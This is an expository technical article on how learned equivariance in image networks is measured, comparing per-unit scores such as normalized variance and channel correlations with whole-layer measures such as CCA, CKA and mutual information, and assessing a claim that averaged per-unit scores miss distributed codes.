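# Single-neuron equivariance scores and distributed coding in neural networks

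## Equivariance, single units and the claim in dispute

A function is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output by a fixed rule. If a photograph is rotated, for example, the output changes in a way that depends only on the rotation, not on what the photograph shows. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) explains that equivariant networks need less training data and cope better with transformations they have not seen before. Engineers can build equivariance into a network, but a network can also learn some of it from its training images. A common way to measure this learned equivariance is to score each small component of the network separately and average the scores. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026), which proposes an alternative measure of the same name, argues that such averages miss information that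 a network holds jointly in many components.

### Layers, units and channels

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights. A unit, or neuron, is one number that the network computes along the way, and its activation is its value for a particular input.

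Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, in which a filter (a small grid of weights) slides across the image and produces one response at every position. The full map of responses from one filter is a channel. A layer with 64 filters on a grid of 32 by 32 positions has 64 channels but 65,536 units. Some researchers score units and others score channels.

A layer with *d* units responds to an image with *d* numbers, which give a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Each unit is one axis of this space, and a weighted sum of units corresponds to a direction, which may run along an axis or at any angle to the axes. The next layer receives only such weighted sums, called readouts, so its structure does not favor the axes over other directions.

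### Equivariance and invariance

Write *x* for an image, *g* for a transformation such as a quarter turn, *gx* for the transformed image, and *f* for everything the network does from the input up to the layer of interest. The layer is equivariant if there is a rule ρ(*g*) such that

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x)

for every image *x* and every transformation *g* in the set under study. Transforming the image and then running the network gives the same activations as running the network and then applying ρ(*g*). The rule may depend on *g* but not on *x*. Mathematicians also require the transformations to form a group, which means that one can combine and undo them, and the rules have to combine in the same way: applying the rule for a quarter turn twice must give the rule for a half turn. The rule ρ(*g*) is the hidden action.

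Invariance is the special case in which ρ(*g*) is the identity, so the activations do not change. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both invariance and equivariance with whole networks. A classifier that tells cats from dogs should be invariant to mirror reflection, since a reflected cat is still a cat. An object detector should be equivariant to rotation, so that the boxes it draws around objects turn with the image.

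An invariant function gives the same output for an image and its transformed copy, so the output doesn't show which of the two was the input. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022) state in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* that invariant maps delete information. This suits a classifier with a single task but is a handicap for a layer that has to support several.

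The hidden action need not resemble the transformation of the image. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, give an example in which rotating the input shifts the feature map sideways. They reserve the term "same-equivariance" for cases where the same transformation applies to input and output. For some hand-designed image descriptions, the action can be worked out on paper. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, do this for the histogram of oriented gradients, an older method that divides an image into cells and records how strongly edges run in each of several orientations within each cell. For a mirror flip, the hidden action is an exact reordering of these numbers that swaps the cells left to right and, within each cell, swaps each orientation with its mirror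 image.

### Why the hidden action is usually unknown

When an input is transformed, researchers know what should happen to an output such as a bounding box or a label. They cannot look up how the network's internal channels should change, because those channels were learned in training rather than designed.

In a simple two-channel layer, one channel measures how fast brightness changes from left to right and the other how fast it changes from bottom to top. When the image turns by an angle θ, both maps turn with it, and each new channel is a weighted sum of the two old ones, with weights cos θ and sin θ up to sign. At 45° each channel is an even mixture of both, which is called channel mixing. At 90° each channel's content moves to the other channel, apart from a sign. A hidden action that moves content whole from one channel to another is called a channel permutation. At 180° each channel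 keeps its own content with the sign reversed. Apart from pixel effects, the layer is perfectly equivariant at every angle. Yet if the two channels are uncorrelated and equally strong, the correlation between a channel's new map and its rotated old map is cos θ, which falls from 1 at 0° to about 0.71 at 45°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°.

Lenc and Vedaldi show that the existence of some hidden action is too weak a test. If a layer is invertible, meaning that one can recover the image from its activations, then a suitable map always exists, because one can undo the layer, transform the image, and run the layer again. Many image representations are at least approximately invertible, so the test should be whether the map is simple and whether the same map works for every image. Lenc and Vedaldi look for linear maps because the next stage of processing is usually a linear classifier or a bank of linear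 filters.

Anyone measuring equivariance then has to assume the hidden action, fit it to data, or use a method that doesn't require it, and each option has drawbacks.

For their score on convolutional layers, Kvinge and colleagues assume that every channel rotates just as the image does, and they acknowledge that this leaves out actions that permute or mix channels. A wrong assumption can give a misleading score. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, ran all 65,536 possible 4-by-4 two-tone images through a Sobel filter, a standard detector of left-to-right brightness change much like the first channel above. They then measured how well the (coarsened) outputs for original and rotated images determine one another, on a scale where 1 means exactly. At 180° the value was 1.0, because a half turn only flips the sign of the response. At 90° it was 0.195.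 Assuming that the response map simply turns with the image would have produced a large measured error at 180°, where the equivariance is perfect.

Lenc and Vedaldi instead fit the action to pairs of original and transformed images. If the action is a general linear map on *d* units, it has *d* × *d* entries, which came to about a million even for small patches of their hand-designed features. Plain least-squares fitting overfitted badly, and they got good results only by limiting how many of the original values could contribute to each transformed value. A fitted action therefore still depends on an assumption about its form.

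Quiroga and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only invariance, where the hidden action is the identity by definition, so any other kind of equivariance counts as change. Schlesinger and colleagues avoid naming the action by comparing the whole set of the layer's responses to originals with the whole set of its responses to transformed copies. They accept that a high value on their practical measure does not establish that the layer followed any particular rule.

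### Where the information can sit

Arguments about "distributed" representations often conflate three claims about where information is held. For example, a layer could encode whether an object leans left or right in single units, in a few weighted sums of units, or only in the whole pattern of activity.

In the simplest case, one unit's activation is high when the object leans right and low when it leans left, so anyone can tell which way the object leans from that unit alone.

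Now suppose one unit outputs *t* + *c* and another outputs *t* − *c*, where *t* is tilt, *c* is image contrast, and contrast varies far more than tilt. Either unit alone is nearly useless for estimating tilt, but half their sum is exactly *t*. The next layer can use this weighted sum directly.

Finally, suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability whichever way the object leans, but always agree when it leans right and disagree when it leans left. Neither unit alone carries any information about the tilt. No single cut-off on a weighted sum of the two separates the cases either, because every such sum averages zero in both. Recovering the tilt requires comparing the units, and the network would need a further non-linear step to do that.

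In a distributed code, the pattern across several units carries information that cannot be read from any single unit. The contrast example and the coin-toss example are both distributed codes, but they require different methods. A search over weighted sums will find the tilt in the contrast example but can miss it in the coin-toss example.

Information can also be spread over a layer without being distributed in this sense. Higgins and colleagues describe a layer in which some units respond to an object's position but not its colour, and others do the reverse. The layer as a whole encodes both properties, but each can still be read from single units.

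### The criticism, premise by premise

The scores that Lin and colleagues have in mind range from an early measure by Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, to those of Kvinge, Quiroga and Bruintjes and their co-authors. Set out in steps, the criticism runs:

1. These measures score each unit or channel separately.
2. They average the scores over the layer.
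3. Averaging treats the units as if they operated independently.
4. Networks encode geometric information jointly, in the pattern across units.
5. So the averages mislead.

Lin and colleagues state the four premises but not the conclusion, though they come close to stating it when they call re-encoded information "invisible to existing metrics".

The first two premises are broadly accurate, with important exceptions. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed averaging only the top-scoring share of units, because different groups of units may be invariant to different transformations, and averaging over all units would give such a network a lower score. Bruintjes and colleagues score equivariance separately from invariance, by comparing each channel with every channel in the layer and keeping the best match. This score can detect content that has moved intact to another channel, but not content that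 has been blended across channels. For the two brightness channels at 45°, the best match would still be only about 0.71.

The third premise is loosely worded. It is correct if it means that a channel-by-channel comparison assumes the hidden action leaves each channel's content in place, or at most moves it whole to another channel. Kvinge and colleagues had already conceded this for their own score. But averaging over units does not assume that they are statistically independent.

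The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which has little support. Lin and colleagues cite only *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) for it. That paper compares representations between layers and between separately trained networks, but does not examine how one layer responds to an image and its rotated copy. It does make the relevant point that if one multiplies a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse, the next layer's output stays the same. Later layers can therefore work just as well from a layer that codes information jointly across units as from one that codes it in single units. This shows that joint coding would do no harm, but it does not show that training produces it.

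Some theory supports the opposite view. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network as a whole is exactly equivariant, and the function it computes essentially determines its weights, then every layer is equivariant under some action on its hidden units, ignoring units that play no part in the computation. In many fully connected networks, that action can only permute and rescale units, not mix them. The condition on the weights has not been proved for ReLU networks, so the result does not settle the question for ordinary image networks.

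There is a parallel, ongoing dispute about language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that individual neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features that researchers extract with a second, specially trained network. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons can be understood one at a time, in image models as well. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replies that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text but a greater number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons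 generally stand for related concepts.

Even if the legible-neuron side is entirely right, some averages of single-neuron equivariance scores will still be misleading. A channel that responds only to vertical edges has a clear meaning, but when the image rotates by 90 degrees, its content moves to the channel for horizontal edges. Comparing each channel only with itself therefore gives a low score even to a layer with no distributed code. The argument's conclusion can thus be true where its fourth premise is false.

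### Two ways to mislead

An average of per-unit scores can go wrong in two directions.

A single-neuron score can miss equivariance that is present. The layer keeps all the information and rearranges it by a fixed rule, but the measurer looks for it in the wrong place and gets a low score. Lin and colleagues worry mainly about this error. They complain that existing tests cannot tell a layer that has lost geometric information from one that has re-encoded it, and a low average is compatible with both.

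It can also suggest stability where information has been lost. A unit that outputs the same value for every image is perfectly invariant to rotation and to every other change in the image. Goodfellow and colleagues guarded against this by setting each unit's threshold so that the unit fires for about one per cent of random inputs, which keeps an always-active unit from being counted as robust. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones, and they suspect that the apparent invariance of trained networks on very unfamiliar images may be just insensitivity.

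The fourth premise matters almost entirely for missed equivariance. False stability doesn't require a distributed code, since a single dead unit can produce it. If a rotation leaves every unit in a layer exactly unchanged, the pattern across the units is unchanged too, so a joint code can't contain a change that the single-unit scores miss. But scores in trained networks are rarely that perfect, and small changes in many units can add up to a signal that the next layer can easily use.

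## Scores computed one unit or channel at a time

To compute any of the per-unit scores that Lin and colleagues criticise, a researcher runs the network on a set of images and on transformed copies of them, records the response of one unit or channel to each, and reduces these responses to a number. The scores differ in what counts as "the same response", which determines which hidden actions each score can detect.

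### Firing around a unit's preferred inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues treat a unit as a detector that either fires or stays silent. For unit *i* the procedure is:

1. Choose a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds for one per cent of random inputs. This share is the global firing rate, G(i).
2. Find the inputs that drive the unit close to its maximum.
3. Make a set of mildly transformed copies of each, such as all rotations of less than 15 degrees.
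4. Compute the share of these copies for which the unit fires, averaged over the preferred inputs. This is the local firing rate, L(i).
5. Divide:

S(i) = L(i) / G(i)

Some units signal their feature with low values rather than high ones. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore also try each unit with its sign reversed and keep the higher score, except in networks whose training pushes average activity down.

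The local rate cannot exceed 1 and the global rate is 0.01, so the highest possible score is 100. A unit that fires no more often around its preferred inputs than elsewhere scores 1. The second layer of one early image network scored 95.3 when a striped pattern shifted sideways but only 19.3 when the camera moved around an object.

Those two numbers come from different kinds of test image. The striped patterns are synthetic, so the experimenter can vary position or orientation alone. For the other test, Goodfellow and colleagues filmed natural scenes at sixty frames per second and used the five frames before and after a given frame as its transformed copies. Video can be used to test rotation in depth, which is hard to produce from a still photograph, but a camera turned by hand also moves in other ways.

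The score assumes that the hidden action is a loose form of the identity. A unit whose response falls by half but stays above the threshold counts as fully robust. The score also ignores how the unit responds to inputs far from its preferred ones.

### Variance across transformations and across images

Quiroga and colleagues drop the threshold and use all of a unit's responses. They take *n* images and *m* transformations, one of which leaves the image alone, and fill in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. Each cell holds the unit's activation for that image under that transformation. Three quantities follow:

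TV (transformation variance) = the average of the variances within each row

SV (sample variance) = the average of the variances within each column

NV (normalized variance) = TV / SV

TV measures how much a unit's response varies when the transformation changes and the image stays the same. It depends on the scale of the unit's responses, which differs greatly between layers, so TV alone can't be compared across a network. Dividing TV by SV, which measures how much the response varies across images under the same transformation, removes this dependence on scale.

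Take a unit, unit A, and show it three images, each plain and flipped:

| | Plain | Flipped | Variance within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Image 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Variance within the column | 2.33 | 1 | |

The variance here is the usual sample variance: the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of values. In the first row the mean is 2 and both values lie 2 away from it, which gives (4 + 4) / 1 = 8. The transformation variance is (8 + 2 + 8) / 3 = 6. The sample variance is (2.33 + 1) / 2 = 1.67. So NV is 6 / 1.67 = 3.6, and flipping an image changes unit A's response much more than swapping the image for another one. (Dividing by the number of values instead would give 2.7. The gap closes as the table grows.)

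An NV of 0 means exact invariance. If the table held only random draws from one distribution, NV would be near 1, so 1 is a natural reference point. Quiroga and colleagues call a unit approximately invariant when its NV is below 1, but they add that no proper theory of approximate invariance exists and that NV can be read only as a ratio. An NV of 0.5, for example, means that changing the image produces twice as much variance as transforming it.

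The ratio is undefined when SV is zero. If TV is also zero, the unit is dead, and Quiroga and colleagues set its NV to 1 "as a compromise". This keeps dead units from being scored as perfectly invariant, but a layer full of them will score about 1, like a layer of moderately sensitive units. If SV is zero and TV is not, they set NV to infinity. This can happen when every image in a collection shows an object centred on a black background. Units at the border receive only black until a shift or a change of scale moves part of an object there.

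NV assumes that the hidden action is the identity at every position of a feature map, so a channel counts as variable even if its map simply rotates with the image.

Quiroga and colleagues also tried two measures related to NV. The first applies analysis of variance, a standard statistical test of whether several groups have the same mean, to the columns of the table. It flagged nearly every unit as variable, which made it useless for comparing layers. It can also miss a lack of invariance, because a unit with responses (4, 0) and (0, 4) has equal column means and would pass, although every flip changes its response completely. The second measure replaces variances with average distances between pairs of responses. This suits units that respond only to some classes of object, because variance around a single mean summarizes their responses poorly. It can also compare whole feature maps using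 any image distance. Computing every pairwise distance is too slow for large data sets, so Quiroga and colleagues compare only images processed in the same batch.

They also compared NV with Goodfellow's score, and report that the older score did not detect the extra invariance of networks trained on transformed images. But their version of Goodfellow's score differed from the original. To save memory, they estimated each threshold from a normal distribution instead of ranking the activations, and their printed formula averages the local firing rate over all images rather than only those the unit prefers. Under that formula, a unit that fires for one image in a hundred, and for a different one in a hundred after a rotation, scores 1, the same as a perfectly invariant unit. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their results are weak evidence about the original score.

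### Similarity between matching channels

Kvinge and colleagues compare whole feature maps. They run the network on the transformed image and take channel *i*. Then they run it on the original image, take the same channel, and transform the resulting map in the way they transformed the image. If the layer is equivariant in the simplest sense, the two maps agree. Their score is

E = − average of S( [f(gx)]ᵢ , g[f(x)]ᵢ )

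where the average runs over images *x*, transformations *g* and channels *i*. S is the cosine similarity: multiply the two maps position by position, add up the products, and divide by the product of the maps' lengths as vectors. The minus sign makes larger values mean less equivariance, and a perfect layer scores −1.

The average includes the transformation that does nothing, for which the two maps are always identical. Kvinge and colleagues mostly use the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, so a layer with zero similarity at the other seven angles would still score −0.125. Rotations by 45 degrees also require interpolating between pixels, and they suspect that the resulting errors accumulate from layer to layer.

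The hidden action assumed here is that each channel's map rotates with the image and stays in its own channel. Lin and colleagues call the independence assumption of such measures implicit, but Kvinge and colleagues state theirs openly, and when they tested networks with a built-in channel permutation, they accounted for it. They also list having to know the hidden action in advance as a limitation, and say a version without this requirement would be particularly valuable. Quiroga and colleagues name the focus on individual activations as a limitation of their measures and propose extending them to groups of units.

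### Pearson correlation and the best match

Bruintjes and colleagues replace cosine similarity with Pearson correlation and let a channel match any other channel in the layer.

Pearson correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean. Without that subtraction, cosine similarity rises when both maps have a large positive mean, whatever their patterns. For example, the maps (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) have a Pearson correlation of 0 but a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding 5 to every value leaves the Pearson correlation at 0 but raises the cosine similarity to 0.99.

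To test whether this happens in practice, Bruintjes and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 (a 44-layer convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. After each block of layers, they measured invariance to a 90-degree rotation with both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. The cosine scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the average size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for the Pearson scores. The test covered one network and one rotation, and the correlation alone does not prove that activation size caused the high scores, since other things also change with depth. But the arithmetic above shows how a higher mean activation can raise a cosine score such as Kvinge's, so one layer can score higher than another without being more equivariant.

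Pearson correlation also has limitations. If a rotation doubles every value in a map, the correlation is still 1, although the next layer receives a signal twice as strong. If a rotation reverses the sign of a map, as in the edge filter under a half turn, the correlation is −1, even though the map keeps all its content. The formula compares positions within a map, so it does not apply as written after global pooling, which reduces each channel to one number. Bruintjes and colleagues report scores for those late layers too.

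With S now standing for Pearson correlation, their two scores for channel *c* are:

Invariance(c, g) = S( f(gx)_c , f(x)_c )

Equivariance(c, g) = the maximum over all channels c′ of S( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c′ )

As printed, the invariance formula compares the new map with the old one without turning the old one first. Bruintjes and colleagues can't have computed that. They state that the equivariance score is always at least as high as the invariance score, which holds only if both use the turned map. They also report a perfect invariance score for a test network with rotationally symmetric filters, and such a network's maps turn with the image. Their "invariance" score is therefore best read as Kvinge's score with Pearson correlation in place of the cosine, comparing each new map with the turned old map from the same channel.

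The equivariance score is less restrictive. It assumes a hidden action in which each map turns with the image and may move as a whole to another channel. For example, when a quarter turn moves the content of a vertical-edge channel to the horizontal-edge channel, the same-channel score is low but the best-match score is high.

This matching is looser than a true channel permutation because several channels can share the same partner, while a permutation sends each channel to a different place. The printed formula also takes the maximum separately for each image, so a channel could match a different partner on each image and still score well, while a permutation keeps the same partner for every image. A layer can therefore get a high best-match score without following any fixed rule.

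### From single scores to a layer score

All these methods produce a long list of numbers, and researchers usually report a summary for each layer.

| Score | Hidden action it assumes | Perfect value | Layer summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues: firing ratio | Identity, near preferred inputs | 100 | Mean of the top-scoring share of units |
| Quiroga and colleagues: NV | Identity at every position | 0 | Plain mean over units or channels |
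| Kvinge and colleagues: cosine | Map turns with the image, same channel | −1 | Plain mean over channels |
| Bruintjes and colleagues: invariance | Map turns with the image, same channel | 1 | Plain mean over channels |
| Bruintjes and colleagues: equivariance | Map turns with the image, any channel | 1 | Plain mean over channels |

Goodfellow and colleagues average only the top-scoring share *p* of units, because a plain mean is low when a few units score very high and the rest do not. If a layer devotes some units to an object's orientation, those units must change when the object turns, which lowers the layer's plain mean. If 20 of 100 units score 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the others score 0, the plain mean is 0.2 and the mean of the top fifth is 1.

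But the top fifth also averages 1 when all 100 units are perfect, so the summary no longer distinguishes a layer with a small robust group from one that is robust throughout. Selecting the highest scores also biases the average upward when measurements are noisy. If all units were equally robust and their measured scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the top fifth would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true value. Goodfellow and colleagues used every unit in one set of experiments and the top 20 per cent in another. Quiroga and colleagues object that there is no method for choosing *p*, and that the right share may differ between transformations. They also point out that the choice is independent of the score, since one can average the top share of any per-unit measure.

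The order of operations also matters for a ratio such as NV. A convolutional channel has a TV and an SV at every position. Quiroga and colleagues average the TVs and SVs separately over the map, then divide. The alternative is to divide at each position and average the ratios.

Suppose a channel has two positions. In the centre, TV is 1 and SV is 2, a ratio of 0.5. At the border, where the channel is nearly silent, TV is 0.02 and SV is 0.001, a ratio of 20. Averaging TV and SV across positions before dividing gives 0.51 / 1.0005, or about 0.51. Averaging the two ratios instead gives 10.25, almost all of it from the border. The border has little effect in the first method because that method weights each position's ratio by its sample variance.

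Quiroga and colleagues chose the first method for this reason, but they use it only within a channel. They score a layer by taking the unweighted mean of its channels' ratios, which can bring the problem back. A channel that barely responds to anything has the same weight as one that carries most of the layer's signal, and a single infinite NV makes the mean infinite.

### The chance level of a best match

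Taking the best of many candidates produces a high score even when none of them is a real match. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out the size of this effect. If a target is unrelated to any of *p* independent candidates and there are *n* observations of each, the square of the largest correlation, multiplied by *n*, behaves like the largest of *p* squared draws from a standard normal distribution, which grows roughly with the logarithm of *p*. The largest correlation expected by chance therefore rises slowly as candidates are added and falls as observations are added.

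In the best-match score, the candidates are channels and the observations are positions in a feature map. If a map has 8 by 8 positions and all 64 values are independent, the best of 64 unrelated channels will have a correlation of about 0.29 on average, and the best of 512 about 0.37. But neighbouring positions usually hold similar values, so a map contains fewer independent observations than positions. If the 64 positions are equivalent to only 16 independent values, these averages rise to about 0.58 and 0.70. A best-match score of 0.6 in a late layer with small maps could therefore be due to chance.

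Real channels are not independent, which lowers these figures, though perhaps only modestly. Fan and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 candidates, half of them strongly correlated with one another, and found that the distribution of the maximum did not depend very strongly on the correlation.

Bruintjes and colleagues did not correct for the effect and report no shuffled pairs or other chance baseline, even when they compare networks of one, two, four and eight times the same width. Their finding that wider networks had lower scores still holds, because chance would have raised the wider networks' scores. The real difference may therefore be larger than the reported one.

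Their conclusion that networks learn rotated versions of a feature in different channels is more open to doubt. It is based on the best-match score for rotation, which was well above the same-channel score in early and middle layers. But the best match can never score lower than the same-channel match, because the same channel is among the candidates, and it will usually score higher by chance alone. One of the networks behind the claim had 20 channels per layer, and with 64 independent values per map, the best of 20 unrelated channels would score about 0.23 on average. Some of the gap is therefore due to chance, and nobody can tell how much without a baseline.

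Researchers who compare neurons between language models correct for the same problem. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares five copies of a model, trained from different random starting points, to find neurons that respond to the same text in all of them. The paper computes each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another copy, then repeats the calculation after multiplying the activations in each layer of the other copy by a random matrix, which turns every neuron into a random mixture of neurons. The "excess correlation" is the difference between the two maxima, averaged over the other copies. It was above 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), uses the same correction and cut-off to follow neurons through training.

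Applied to equivariance, a random mixture would test whether single channels match better than arbitrary mixtures of channels do, because each original image stays paired with its own transformed copy. Measuring chance alone requires breaking that pairing, as Schlesinger and colleagues do for their whole-layer measures. For a best-match score, this means comparing the maps of a transformed image with the turned maps of a different image, taking the maximum over channels as before, and subtracting the result from the score. Another safeguard is to choose each channel's partner on one set of images and compute the correlation on a second set. Lucky matches in the first set then can't inflate the score, and each channel must have the same partner for every image.

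The problem gets worse when one searches over combinations of channels. Fan and colleagues also let the target match the best weighted sum of several candidates, and the highest score expected by chance grows quickly with the number of candidates in the sum. A chance baseline is therefore even more necessary for fitted mixtures than for single channels.

### What the scores are good for

Per-unit scores take little compute. The time to compute NV is proportional to the product of the numbers of units, images and transformations, and a program can update the means and variances as it goes, without storing the activations. Few images are needed. Quiroga and colleagues used a table of 2,304 images and 2,304 transformations, about 5.3 million cells per unit, as their reference. With only 24 of each, about 600 cells, the result differed by at most 10.6 per cent, and with 385 of each by at most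 1.5 per cent. Kvinge and colleagues used 50 images and found that more made no substantial difference. None of the scores requires labels or fitting a large matrix to describe the hidden action. Goodfellow's score is the most awkward to compute, since finding an exact threshold means keeping and ranking all of a unit's activations.

These scores also require the researcher to choose the transformations beforehand, so a unit with a poor rotation score may still be very stable under changes that were not tested. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead searches for image changes that leave a given unit's response intact. It argues that this gives a richer and more accurate picture of what a unit tolerates than tests with preset transformations, including, by its account, those of Goodfellow and colleagues.

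The main advantage of per-unit scores is that they are local. *Transformational Measures*, the documentation for the tmeasures software library, which computes such scores, includes a heatmap of a network's invariance to rotation, with one column per layer and one block per neuron or feature map. It shows whether a layer's average comes from many moderately stable units or from a mixture of very stable and very unstable ones. Readers can also find dead units and infinite ratios at image borders before these distort the average, and then look up the images that make a particular unit change.

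## Scores computed on the whole layer

A joint score uses the activations of many units, so it can in principle detect content that a transformation has spread over several of them. Most joint methods start from two matrices. X holds the activations for *n* original images, with one row per image and one column per unit. Y holds the activations for the transformed copies, with the rows in the same order. The researcher subtracts each column's mean, then tests whether one fixed rule turns every row of X into the matching row of Y.

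### Fitting the hidden action

Lenc and Vedaldi estimate the rule by finding a matrix A and a vector b that minimize

E(A, b) = λR(A) + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(gxᵢ), A f(xᵢ) + b )

where ℓ is the distance between the actual and predicted activations, R is a penalty on complicated matrices, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With squared distance and no penalty, this is ordinary linear regression, and the usual summary is the share of variance that the fit explains:

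R² = 1 − min_B ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A perfect R² in one direction is not enough to establish equivariance. If rotating the image erased half of what the layer encodes, one could still predict Y from X but not X from Y, so it is worth fitting the map both ways.

To guard against the overfitting described earlier, Lenc and Vedaldi allow only *k* non-zero entries in each row of A, and only for units near where the transformation moves the content. On the histogram of oriented gradients, *k* = 5 worked best, which left 0.2 per cent of the entries non-zero. For a half turn, where the true action is an exact reordering, this version made no error on new images, while plain regression and regression with a penalty on large entries both failed to recover the reordering. Restricting the neighbourhood to 3 by 3 cells also cut the fitting time for their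 largest array from 281 seconds to 13.

The form used for convolutional layers is still more compact. It moves every position as the transformation moves it in the image, then mixes the channels with the same small bank of filters everywhere. For a layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, a full matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries, while the compact form with 3-by-3 filters has about 37,000.

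A fitted map also describes the hidden action, which most joint scores do not. Each row shows which old channels contribute to a new one, so a researcher can tell a channel permutation from channel mixing. Lenc and Vedaldi derive a per-channel invariance score from the map by dividing the length of a channel's row by the length of the same row without the channel's own entry. The ratio is large when the channel's old value is the best predictor of its new value.

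However, each transformation has its own fitted map, and the objective does not ensure that these maps combine correctly. For example, applying the quarter-turn map twice should have the same effect as applying the half-turn map once, but a researcher has to check this separately.

### Canonical correlation and Procrustes alignment

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the original activations and a weighted sum of the transformed ones that correlate as strongly as possible across images:

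ρ₁ = max over w, v of corr(Xw, Yv)

Canonical correlation analysis then finds the next best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until one side has no directions left. The layer's score is the mean of the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … or of their squares. If some invertible matrix turns X into Y, every correlation is 1. For the two brightness channels at 45 degrees, each channel's correlation with itself is 0.71, but both canonical correlations are 1.

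CCA gives every direction of activation space equal weight, including directions in which the activations barely vary and are mostly noise. A common variant, SVCCA, therefore begins with a singular value decomposition, which re-expresses the layer as uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. It then applies CCA to only the highest-variance directions, keeping enough to account for a fixed share of the variance, often 99 per cent.

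Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections of activation space. It finds the orthogonal matrix Q, one that preserves all lengths and angles, that minimizes

‖Y − XQ‖²

and reports the remaining error. A channel permutation is orthogonal, and so is the mixing of the two brightness channels. A map that doubles one channel and leaves the others alone is not.

### Centred kernel alignment

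Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between images instead of matching units. From X one computes an *n*-by-*n* table of dot products between the activations for every pair of images, and from Y a second such table. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. In its linear form it equals

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

and runs from 0 to 1. Other versions replace the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance, but Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kinds gave similar results in most of their experiments.

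Schlesinger and colleagues test equivariance by computing, for each layer and each rotation, the CKA between the activations for the original images and those for the rotated copies. If the layer is equivariant and its hidden action is orthogonal, the action preserves the dot product between every pair of activations. The original and rotated images then give the same table of dot products, so CKA is 1. A value below 1 therefore rules out exact equivariance with an orthogonal hidden action.

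A linear CKA value of 1 means that some orthogonal map, with an overall rescaling, relates the two sets of activations for these images and this rotation. This does not prove equivariance, because the map might fail on other images, and the maps for different rotations might not combine as equivariance requires. A fully invariant layer also gets 1, so CKA does not distinguish invariance from other kinds of equivariance.

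Schlesinger and colleagues justify the restriction to orthogonal actions with a theorem that, for rotations and other compact groups, a change of basis can make any linear hidden action orthogonal. But CKA uses the network's own basis, where the action may not be orthogonal. They assume that it is approximately orthogonal in networks trained on transformed images.

The assumption can fail even for a simple swap of channels. Suppose one channel records the strength of vertical edges and another the strength of horizontal edges, with responses ten times larger. Suppose also that the two kinds of edge are uncorrelated and equally strong in the images. After a quarter turn, each channel's content moves to the other, growing tenfold or shrinking tenfold on the way. The layer follows a fixed rule and is exactly equivariant, but its linear CKA is

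(100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.02

The best-match Pearson score compares single channels and ignores their scale, so it would be 1 here and would detect the equivariance that the joint score misses.

Researchers disagree about whether a score should ignore such rescaling. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should not, because training depends on scale, with gradient descent learning fastest along the directions with the most variance. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, add that batch normalization, a routine step that rescales activations, is an invertible linear map and yet changes how a network behaves. The argument for ignoring scale is that the next layer's weights can compensate for any invertible map. This is reasonable when comparing two networks, each with its own next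 layer. It is weaker for equivariance, because the same next layer, with the same weights, receives both the original and the transformed activations. In the edge example, a low CKA wrongly indicates a lack of equivariance, but it does reflect a real change in the signal.

### Normalized mutual information

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Dividing it by the average of the two variables' entropies, H(X) and H(Y), gives normalized mutual information:

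NMI(X, Y) = 2 I(X; Y) / ( H(X) + H(Y) )

NMI is 1 exactly when each variable determines the other. An equivariant layer meets this condition whatever form its hidden action takes, because the action is invertible. An NMI below 1 is therefore stronger evidence against equivariance than a CKA below 1.

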